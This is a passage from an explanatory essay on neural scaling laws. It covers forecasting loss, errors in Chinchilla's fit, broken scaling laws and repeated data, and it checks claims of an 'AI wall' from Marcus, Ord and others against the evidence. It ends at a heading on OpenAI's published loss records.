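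At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent, that model would have reached turn 69, so its error rate was clearly not constant. To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the record had no errors, but they also got worse when it did. A model that sees its own errors becomes more likely to make others, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show it.

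In a second test, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn, and the team measured the longest list each could handle with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant, these lengths would imply per-step accuracies of about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.95 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet. A single-step test could hardly separate the two, although GPT-5 managed about five times as many steps. All four models date from 2025, so these results illustrate the effect but don't describe current systems.

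The formula can overestimate success on real work because of self-conditioning, or underestimate it because models can notice and correct mistakes. Real steps also differ in difficulty. If a task contains one step that a model gets right only half the time, perfecting all the routine steps cannot raise its success rate above 50 per cent. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe improvement on their adding task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

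## Telling expected flattening from a departure from the scaling law

To check whether a large run departs from the scaling law, researchers must predict its loss from smaller runs before anyone sees the result.

### Predict, compare and convert the miss

The check has five steps:

1. Train a series of small models by one recipe, at several levels of compute.
2. Fit a scaling law to most of them, and test it on the rest.
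3. Write down the predicted loss of the large run, with a range, before the run finishes.
4. Train the large model by the same recipe, and measure its loss on the same text.
5. Convert any miss into compute.

The last step is needed because a miss of 0.01 sounds trivial and may not be. Suppose a run does only as well as the law predicts for a fraction m of the compute it used. The law gives a reducible loss of K/C^κ, so the observed reducible loss is K/(m × C)^κ. Dividing one by the other gives

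observed reducible loss ÷ predicted reducible loss = m^(−κ)

In the illustrative law with a floor of 1.69, a run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations should have a reducible loss of 0.175. If the developer measures a total loss of 1.875, the reducible loss is 0.185, which is 1.057 times the expected value. Chinchilla's constants give a κ of 0.154, so m is 1.057^(−1/0.154), or about 0.70.

The run therefore performed as the scaling law predicts for about 70 per cent of its compute, although its total loss was only half a per cent too high. Near the predicted value, each 1 per cent of extra reducible loss is equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of the compute. With a reducible loss of 0.165, the run would instead have matched the prediction for 1.47 times its compute, and a better training method would show up in this way.

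The Delphi models from the previous section were built for this kind of check. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team preregistered a forecast of the largest run's final loss, and the forecast was accurate to within 0.2 per cent. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model using 10²³ operations, 300 times the compute behind the forecast.

A single accurate forecast could be partly luck. *Meta Models* (2026) reports an average error of 0.018 for the team's forecasts of seven held-out Delphi runs. A plain Chinchilla formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, had an average error of 0.149 on the same seven. Anyone relying on the plain formula would have seen a large departure from the scaling law in runs that the team had forecast well.

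The same paper also forecast the losses of a larger Marin run. The forecast was fixed on 25 August 2026, when the run was about 4 per cent complete, and scored on the next 14 measurements, the last of which came at 14.6 per cent completion. The average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own law, and all 14 losses fell within the forecast's 90 per cent range.

The forecast for the end of the run was a loss of 2.03, with a range of 1.85 to 2.46. The last loss scored was 2.25, so the final result would have counted as consistent with the forecast even if the loss had stopped falling that day.

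### Why the floor is the weak point

Converting the losses into compute means subtracting the floor from both, so any error in the floor affects the result. Chinchilla's two sets of constants show how much this matters.

Rounding explains part of the gap between them, and the rest comes from a fitting program that stopped too early. The program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the misfit between formula and data, and it stops when the improvement becomes negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the misfit over their data points instead of adding it up, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before the constants had settled.

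The problem was visible in the original paper's estimate of the exponent for how model size should grow with compute, which it put between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and the original team had probably made fewer than 500.

For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the next table compares the original constants at full precision with the re-fit.

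| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Original fit, unrounded | Re-fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.001 |
| 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.106 | 2.131 | 0.025 |
| 100 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.897 | 1.955 | 0.058 |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.083 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.124 |

The two laws predict almost the same loss at a billion parameters, but their predictions diverge at larger sizes. Suppose a developer trains the trillion-parameter model and measures a loss of 1.878. This is exactly what the re-fit predicts, but according to the original fit, about 2 per cent of the compute should have been enough to reach that loss. A commentator relying on the original fit could therefore report a catastrophic failure of scaling.

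The re-fit is better, but its floor is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses off the colours of the dots in a published figure, which limited precision to about 0.01. They give the floor a standard error of 0.03. They also left out five runs trained on very little data for their size (less than 0.4 tokens per parameter). Adding those five to the other 240 raises the floor from 1.82 to 1.89.

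Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data is more reliable than its loss forecasts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms the advice despite the faulty fit. The advice depends on how the penalty for limited parameters compares with the penalty for limited data, and the loss floor doesn't affect that comparison.

An error in the floor also affects the other constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a wrong floor can distort the exponent, since a lower floor with a gentler slope may fit the same points about as well as a higher floor with a steeper one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that an error in the exponent matters more the further the forecast extends. If the exponent is off by 0.01, the reducible loss forecast at 300 times beyond the data will be wrong by a factor of 300^0.01, or 6 per cent.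 That is as large as the error in the worked example, which was equivalent to losing 30 per cent of the compute.

*Ambiguous Fits* measured how much extrapolations from the same runs can differ. It fitted four published series of runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction and Delphi, by the standard method, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. It extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most pessimistic curves required 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic ones to reach a given loss.

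Those are extremes, and most acceptable fits lie between them. Some of the spread comes from poor optimization, because the standard fits were 2 to 180 per cent worse than the best possible. But better optimization doesn't remove the problem, since two fits to an artificial dataset, both within 1 per cent of the optimum, still gave values for the compute that differed by a factor of 75.

Delphi's accurate forecast came from one of these four series, so a good forecast is possible even when the data are also consistent with very different ones. Marin's law predicted runs it had not been fitted to, which is much stronger evidence for it than a close fit to the small runs.

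### Straight lines and broken scaling laws

Nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short range, so a straight stretch on a log-log chart does not prove a power law, though people often take it as proof. The three smallest runs in the illustrative table, with losses of 2.200, 2.047 and 1.940, follow a law with a floor, so their log-log plot is curved. Yet a straight line through the first and last points passes through 2.066 in the middle. That is 0.019 above the true value, a gap no larger than the random variation Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs.

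If extended far enough, that line falls below the floor, as does the power law without a floor in the second section. Three tenfold steps beyond the data, a run that followed the true law exactly would seem to have missed the forecast by 0.17.

The slope can also change for real. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, and compute as the input, it is

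L = E + (b/C^c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Well below d, the second bracket is close to 1 and the reducible loss falls with exponent c₀. Far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁, so the slope is shallower if c₁ is negative and steeper if it is positive. The constant f sets how gradual the change is.

Suppose the illustrative law has a break at 6 × 10²⁴ operations, after which its exponent drops from 0.154 to 0.074 (with f at 0.5). At a tenth of that compute, the break raises the reducible loss by 0.04 per cent, which no experiment could detect, so even a very careful fit to runs up to that size would give no warning. At ten times that compute, the break raises the reducible loss by 20 per cent, and the old law would have reached the same loss with only 30 per cent of the compute.

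Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler forms on a benchmark of image and language tasks. It gave the best extrapolation on 69 per cent of the image tasks, where the next best form was best on 14 per cent, and on 75 per cent of the language tasks. It can also describe double descent, in which results get worse as the model or dataset grows, then improve again. A departure from a simple power law therefore needn't lead to a plateau, and the curve may even become steeper later.

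The paper acknowledges that, with enough segments, the formula can fit any smooth curve. An analyst who adds a break after seeing a disappointing run can therefore always make the run agree with the law. To prevent this, the analyst has to fix the number of breaks before the run, like the rest of the forecast. Even then, no formula can locate a break that lies wholly beyond the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes both broken laws and their simpler rivals because fitting a single best curve hides how uncertain its extension is.

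The pattern of differences between measured and predicted loss is more informative than any single difference. If the differences scatter around zero, the law is holding. If they grow steadily in one direction as compute rises, the slope or the floor is wrong, or has changed. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends looking for such trends before committing a larger budget. One bad run among several good ones more likely indicates a fault in that run.

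### A flat line with a real cause

Some plateaus on scaling charts are real. For example, loss levels off if developers enlarge a model without giving it more data. Chinchilla's published constants show what such a chart looks like with the training data fixed at 300 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 2.295 | |
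| 10 billion | 1.8 × 10²² | 2.103 | 0.192 |
| 100 billion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 2.015 | 0.088 |
| 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.975 | 0.040 |
| 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.957 | 0.018 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.941 | |

On a chart with a logarithmic parameter axis, the curve levels off at 1.94. Changing the axes doesn't remove this limit, which is the sum of the floor, 1.69, and a data penalty of 0.25 that extra parameters can't reduce.

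The same formula predicts a loss of 1.937 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 10-trillion-parameter model would use about 30 times as much compute and still have a higher loss. With the re-fitted constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, slightly above the curve's limit of 1.95, but the curve still has a limit.

More data would lower the limit. Giving the trillion-parameter model ten times the data would lower its loss from 1.975 to 1.856, while giving it ten times the parameters would lower it by only 0.018. A chart of loss against parameters alone can't distinguish a limit on data from a limit on scaling, so telling them apart requires changing the data.

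### Repeating the data

A developer who has run out of fresh text can train on the same text again. Each pass through the data is called an epoch. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues studied how much the later epochs help. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that training for about four epochs does almost no harm compared with using fresh data, that meaningful gains continue to about 16 epochs, and that the gains end at about 40.

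Their law replaces the number of tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the value of repeated tokens decays exponentially. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of extra epochs after the first, the effective number is

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) notes that D′ can't exceed (1 + R*) × U, however many epochs the developer adds. The table uses an illustrative R* of 15 and starts from 300 billion unique tokens. The last column uses Chinchilla's published constants and assumes unlimited parameters.

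| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 1.941 |
| 4 | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.864 |
| 16 | 4.8 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 1.820 |
| 40 | 12 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 1.808 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.8 trillion | 1.806 |

Repeating the data lowers the limit a lot at first and then hardly at all. Going from 16 to 40 epochs takes 2.5 times the compute at any model size but lowers the limit by only 0.012. A chart of loss against compute would flatten there, and more compute would not help.

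These figures are a best case because the formula never lets loss rise. In practice, too many epochs can cause overfitting, where the model learns peculiarities of its training text and gets worse on new text. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied how to train a model with fixed data and no limit on compute. Increasing the epochs and parameters in the usual way led to overfitting. They then tuned weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training, and found that the best value was 30 times the standard one. With that change, loss fell steadily as a power law in the number of parameters.

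The upturn that Kim and colleagues first saw could easily have been mistaken for a hard limit on scaling, but changing one setting removed it. The new curve still approaches a limit, which the team uses to estimate the best achievable loss. But the point at which extra parameters stop helping depends on both the training recipe and the amount of text.

The right scaling formula for repeated data is still unsettled. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that Chinchilla's separate penalties for parameters and data are the wrong form once data repeat, because the two interact. Their own law includes this interaction and fits such experiments substantially better. Using it, they estimated that randomly masking some of the input during training was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. If they are right, a developer who applies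 the plain Chinchilla formula to a run with many epochs may see an apparent departure from the scaling law that is an artifact of the formula.

### How large a departure outsiders could detect

A gap between the predicted and measured loss is evidence of a departure from the scaling law only if it is larger than the forecast's ordinary error. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Their best predictions were typically off by about 4 per cent of the loss. Part of that error is unavoidable, since repeating a training run from a different random starting point has changed the loss by up to 3.5 per cent in published reports.

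For the illustrative run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, an error of 4 per cent in the loss is 0.075, which is as much as the loss fell over the last tenfold increase in compute. The table converts this error and three others into equivalent amounts of compute, as if each applied to that run.

| Source of the error | Error in loss | Compute the run could lose without exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Marin's forecast of the largest Delphi run | 0.004 | 13% |
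| Marin's forecasts of seven Delphi runs, average | 0.018 | 47% |
| Best typical error of Choshen and colleagues | 0.075 | 90% |
| Plain Chinchilla formula on the same Delphi runs, average | 0.149 | 98% |

The conversion is rough, because the studies used different texts and models. Still, a developer with a careful series of small runs might notice that a large run had wasted a seventh of its compute, while an outsider with published losses and a standard formula could miss nine tenths being wasted.

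Outsiders do even worse when they borrow a law from another family of models. Choshen and colleagues took the constants for model size from earlier work and estimated the rest from the new family. The error was below 1 per cent for OLMo, an open model family. For Meta's OPT models, the error in predicting the 175-billion-parameter version was 37 per cent from a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 15 per cent from one with 30 billion.

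The choice of formula also affects how well a fit extrapolates. *Skaling* (2026) tested Chinchilla's form on a published grid of runs. When the form was fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, its error was about four times as large when extrapolating far beyond the fitted runs as when interpolating between them. A second form, which lets parameters and data interact, cut the extrapolation error by 84 per cent. But when both were fitted to the full grid, they extrapolated almost equally well, so the second form mainly made up for missing data.

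Poor tuning of the small models can create a false departure as well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. With four combinations of training settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 they saw one, but it predicted poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

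Small models are the most sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 8 per cent of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million. Careless tuning therefore tends to worsen the results of small models more than those of large ones. This makes the fitted line too steep and its forecast too optimistic, so a good large run looks disappointing by comparison.

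Published research often lacks the details needed to rule this out. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Only 19 supplied their analysis code, and 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or operations. Only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law remains accurate.

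For a commercial model, an outsider may not know the parameter count, the amount of data, the number of epochs or the compute. An error in the compute estimate directly affects the verdict. If a run followed the law exactly but a commentator believes it used twice as much compute as it did, the formula will show that the run was worth only half the assumed compute.

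## Reports of an AI wall checked against their charts

Commentators have announced an AI wall since at least 2018, but almost none of them had the loss figures needed to test a scaling law. They argued from error rates, benchmark scores, company leaks, their own trials of new models and charts of computing power. Some of this evidence was good, but it usually supported a narrower claim than the one in the headline.

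Toby Ord, the philosopher who named the log-x chart, distinguishes three things people mean by "scaling". The first is the scaling law, which relates compute to loss. The second is how fast developers increase the training compute of their best models. The third is how much more useful a model becomes with each tenfold increase in compute. Any of these can falter while the others continue.

Ord is neutral on whether the law still holds. He thinks the yearly growth in training compute for leading models has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase now brings less practical benefit. Developers may already have used most of the books ever written, leaving them with material such as Reddit comments. As an extreme case, Ord imagines a model trained on Wikipedia and then on an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling, but it would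 not become more capable in the real world.

### Image recognition, 2018 to 2022

*AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) used a chart from OpenAI to argue that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, does not scale. The chart plots the compute used to train well-known models against their dates, with compute on a logarithmic vertical axis. It includes no measure of results, so it can't show what the compute achieved.

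In his text, Piekniewski wrote that image classifiers had "pretty much saturated" at 100 times the compute of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. He also doubted that models with 1,000 times AlexNet's parameters were even 100 times as capable. No scaling law has predicted returns in proportion to size. Image recognition was still improving, though with steeply diminishing returns. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2018 the network NASNet-A had half AlexNet's error rate but took more than 1,000 times as much computing.

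Piekniewski's point about data was sounder than his argument from the chart. He wrote that additional compute "does not buy much without order of magnitude more data samples", which is the fixed-data limit described in the previous section. But he wrongly thought that only simulated games could supply that much data. Two years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens of text. His evidence on self-driving cars concerned practical value, and some of it was solid, such as the Nvidia test car that could not go ten miles without a human taking over. He also counted the AI researcher Andrew Ng's tweets, which fell from 0.80 a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018.

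In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues reviewed 1,058 papers and plotted error on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, against compute on two logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.11, so the compute required grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. Halving the error would take about 500 (2⁹) times as much compute. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent was wide, from 7 to 13.9. The points came from many teams using different methods, whereas a scaling law is normally fitted to models trained with the same recipe.

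The team then extrapolated from the lowest error rate at the time, 11.5 per cent. The table compares the team's published projections with those implied by the ninth power alone.

| Target error | Compute needed at the ninth power | Published power-law projection | Published exponential projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 times | 100,000 times | 10¹³ times |
| 1% | 3.5 billion times | 10¹⁴ times | 10¹⁰⁶ times |

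The published power-law figures fit an exponent of about 14, which the team found when it estimated compute from the hardware and running time. The exponent greatly affects the estimated cost. The 2021 article gives an exponent of nine and a cost of $100 billion for a 5 per cent error rate, but starting from the team's figure of about $1 million, that exponent implies roughly $2 billion. The exponential curve fitted the existing data about as well as the power law but required 100 million times as much compute to reach the 5 per cent target.

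Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay such sums. They argued that researchers would have to find more efficient methods or progress would stall. They estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, algorithms alone would take 15 years to match a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

The 2021 article also shows that a date axis leaves out the compute needed to reduce error. One of its charts plots error against the year, and the trend reaches 5 per cent in 2025. The chart below it plots the same errors against compute and indicates that reaching 5 per cent would emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month.

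In a 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues listed a best image-recognition accuracy of 91.0 per cent, or an error rate of 9 per cent. They also raised their estimate of the exponent to 12.5, which means that halving the error takes over 5,000 times the compute. Image recognition had kept improving, but with even lower returns to compute than they first estimated. They had correctly read diminishing returns from their log-log chart. Their forecast that costs would soon constrain the field is harder to defend for language models, where companies went on to spend far more. The revision left out generative language models because it covered only tests with exact right and wrong answers.

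### Marcus's wall

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022 by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is the best-known wall claim and has no chart of its own. Marcus wrote in the text that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", which is more cautious than the standstill the title suggests. As evidence, he cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 began to falter on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

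Marcus's main objection was that predicting words does not measure comprehension. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given GPT-3 a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Changing a chart's axes does not address this objection, since a model could follow its scaling law perfectly and still fail such tests. Marcus also said the scaling laws were observations that might not hold forever, which Kaplan and colleagues had already accepted.

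Later evidence gave less support to the suggestion that scaling was near its limits. Forethought's essay puts the compute of GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ operations and that of GPT-4, released a year after Marcus's article, at 2 × 10²⁵. It calls the improvement between them "very perceptible". Marcus later conceded, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, that scaling had "undeniably helped", but maintained that it had solved none of the problems he had listed.

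Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that his 2022 essay was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person). In a retrospective nearly three years after the essay, he wrote that he had published it "too soon", meaning that the world had not been ready for it.

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, restated the claim, arguing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. Much of the evidence was indirect. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had welcomed scepticism about scaling laws. Marcus also mentioned that the payments company Klarna had become less enthusiastic about AI and that a wearable AI gadget had failed, but both are weak evidence about returns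 to compute.

Marcus's most relevant example was Grok 3, which Elon Musk said had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2. Marcus found that it still made things up, including an earthquake in Montana. Under the illustrative scaling law from the second section, 15 times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so errors should remain. Marcus gave examples only from Grok 3, but to show that the extra compute had brought little practical benefit, he would have needed to compare how often Grok 2 and Grok 3 failed on the same questions.

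Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers. This later progress doesn't refute the claim about pure scaling, because developers were adding other methods to pre-training, as Marcus said they would have to. His prediction that extra reasoning time would probably not be enough to rescue generative AI looks much weaker.

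### Rare concepts and a possible peak

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (April 2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues examined 34 models that classify, retrieve or generate images. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as an animal species or an object, appeared in the models' training data and compared these counts with how well the models handled each concept.

On the log-x charts of performance against the number of examples, the points lie close to straight lines, so performance grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept therefore improves performance about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

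Two checks make the result more convincing. The trend held in models trained on a set of 200 million images after the 50 million most similar to the tests were removed. It also appeared in models trained only on artificial images and captions. Rare concepts remain difficult because more than two thirds of the concepts hardly appear in the training data.

The computer scientist Mike Pound discussed the paper in *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*, a video on the channel Computerphile. Sellinger (2024), a blogger who wrote about the video that May, described its subject as either a peak or "further and further diminishing returns". The paper supports only the second description, because a straight line on a log-x chart has no peak.

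The horizontal axis also compares only common and rare concepts within a training set, which is narrower than the video's title suggests. It doesn't show what happens as models or their total compute grow. Where the team compared models, the larger ones were catching up on rare concepts. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but among the more capable models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the new test.

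The paper appeared in the same month that, according to Epoch AI, its index began rising faster. The index mainly tracks language models and general ability, so it is a poor test of the paper's finding. It is more useful for answering the question in the video's title, and by that measure generative AI had not peaked.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported a few days later that Orion had not performed as well as OpenAI wanted. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued.

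These reports contained no chart, so nobody can dismiss them as a misreading of an axis. Their sources could also have known what OpenAI had predicted for Orion. But the reports did not give Orion's predicted and measured loss, so they could not show that the model departed from the scaling law.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord puts GPT-4.5's training compute at ten times GPT-4's. The next table applies the illustrative scaling law to that figure and to Forethought's figures for the earlier models.

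| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase on the row above | Predicted reducible loss | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 × 10²¹ | | 0.544 | |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 75 times | 0.278 | 0.266 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 67 times | 0.145 | 0.133 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10 times | 0.102 | 0.043 |

These figures don't estimate the models' actual losses, because OpenAI used different data and methods for each model and GPT-3 did not follow Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data. The table does show how much of a slowdown to expect when nothing has gone wrong. GPT-4.5's predicted gain is a third of GPT-4's, partly because returns diminish and partly because OpenAI increased compute by a much smaller factor. With a seventyfold increase, the predicted gain would have been 0.070, about half of GPT-4's.

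The Information's comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is what the power law predicts. Bloomberg's report is more troubling for OpenAI, because the company presumably knew how much compute it was using when it set its target.

Ord regards GPT-4.5 as evidence that the practical value of scaling has fallen. He notes that OpenAI was disappointed with the model and soon withdrew it. He also argues that if a company can't afford to run a larger model for its customers, this helps explain why pre-training has stalled and doesn't defend it. In an online exchange, a critic replied that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. Ord answered that climbing about half of one benchmark was slower progress than he had expected, because GPT-4 had improved so much on its predecessor that researchers needed new benchmarks. He accepted that this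 evidence was subjective and open to dispute.

The available evidence supports Ord's claim about value better than it supports a departure from the law. It doesn't rule out a departure, but Ord sees no particular reason to think one occurred.

### GPT-5 and the size of a step

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4, and some took their disappointment as a sign that AI progress was ending. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compared developers to carmakers that could no longer build much better cars and were tuning their existing ones instead. The tuning stood for post-training, which he thought raised scores on particular benchmarks but no longer produced large leaps in practical ability. He quoted Marcus, who said he didn't hear many companies calling the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

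This was a claim about practical value, supported by impressions. It was weak evidence about returns to training compute, because OpenAI had hardly increased that compute. Ord notes that, by Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's leading model in early 2026 had used only about twice as much as the original GPT-4. Under the illustrative law, a doubling from GPT-4's level lowers the loss by 0.015, which is less than the random variation between Kaplan and colleagues' training runs. OpenAI's own loss figures, covered in the next section, are nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Such a flat stretch mostly reflects how OpenAI chose to use its compute.

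Scores kept rising after GPT-5. The table gives results from Epoch AI's index for models that set a new record.

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

The best score rose by about 0.8 points a month between o3 and GPT-5, and by about 1.2 points a month over the next seven months. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, which could explain the change in speed but not the continued rise.

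Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which each unit always represents the same improvement, as each degree Celsius always represents the same difference in temperature. If that is right, critics can't establish that GPT-5 was a "small increment", and Epoch AI's finding that progress nearly doubled in speed holds only for Epoch's own index. The order of the models is better established than the distances between them, and it is enough to rule out a standstill after GPT-5.

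Revenue is another possible measure of value, but OpenAI's charts don't show how much of its revenue growth came from scaling. In the charts, compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year, and OpenAI presented the first as a cause of the second. Ord was sceptical in the discussion thread with Tremlett. If compute caused the revenue, revenue would be almost exactly proportional to compute, even though loss responds to compute with an exponent of about 0.05. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he doubted that ten times the compute in a single year would have brought ten times the revenue.

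### The "era of the logarithm"

*Embrace the Logarithms*, an undated blog post from 2026, said that AI's exponential era was over and that "we're in the era of the logarithm now". Its charts plot benchmark scores against dates, with a linear vertical axis. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best scores rose from about 70 per cent in early 2023 to 88 per cent in mid-2024, but GPT-5 reached only 90 per cent.

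The post correctly attributes much of this flattening to the ceiling on scores rather than to loss. That contradicts its heading, "Why the Scaling Laws Broke", because the scaling law the post describes is about loss, and the post has no loss data. A curve with a ceiling also differs from a logarithm, which grows without limit.

The ceiling on MMLU scores doesn't fully explain the slowdown. The odds of a correct answer rose 3.1-fold in the first 18 months and only 1.2-fold in the next 18. If faulty questions limit the best possible score to 93 per cent, the figures become 5.8-fold and 1.7-fold, so progress slowed either way. But the chart has no compute axis, and slower growth in training compute would produce the same pattern without any change in the returns to compute.

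The post's other two charts are less convincing. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software test, scores rose from about 18 per cent in mid-2024 to between 75 and 80 per cent in late 2025. The post infers a plateau from the small gap between leading models, which now score within 5 to 10 points of each other, but they could be just as close while all of them improve. On GPQA, the science test, the post reports scores above 100 per cent, which is impossible because the score is the percentage of correct answers.

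It advised software product developers to stop waiting for better models and predicted that moving from GPT-5 to GPT-6 would not enable new kinds of use. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3, described earlier, is some evidence against that prediction, though one benchmark doesn't establish what customers can do with a model.

In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) made a more careful case that AI progress was slowing. It re-examined METR's finding that the length of tasks AI models can complete was growing exponentially. METR had reported that an S-shaped curve fitted to its data would not reach its inflection point, where growth is fastest, until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted such a curve and concluded that the inflection point had already passed.

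This prediction is stronger than it may seem. If task length itself follows a logistic curve, the standard S-shape, it reaches half its final value at the inflection point and can never double again after that. METR's task lengths now double about every 3.6 months, so they would have exceeded any ceiling that close within a few months.

Ord's forecast has not yet been confirmed or refuted. In February 2026 he expected a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027. He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as pre-training, and then increase both about tenfold again. After that, further gains would depend on much larger budgets or new methods. He added that METR's task lengths might keep rising because developers were spending more on each task, so METR's latest figures alone don't prove him wrong. Testing his view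 would require results at a fixed cost per task and evidence from work that is hard to score automatically, where he expects reinforcement learning to help least.

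## What the loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Almost everyone in these disputes argued without knowing the losses of the leading commercial models. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Loss was still falling at both companies, so it had not plateaued in 2026. OpenAI's loss had earlier stayed flat for almost three years, then fallen steeply. But both companies plotted loss against dates, so it's impossible to tell from the charts alone whether the models followed a scaling law.

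### OpenAI's record on its own code

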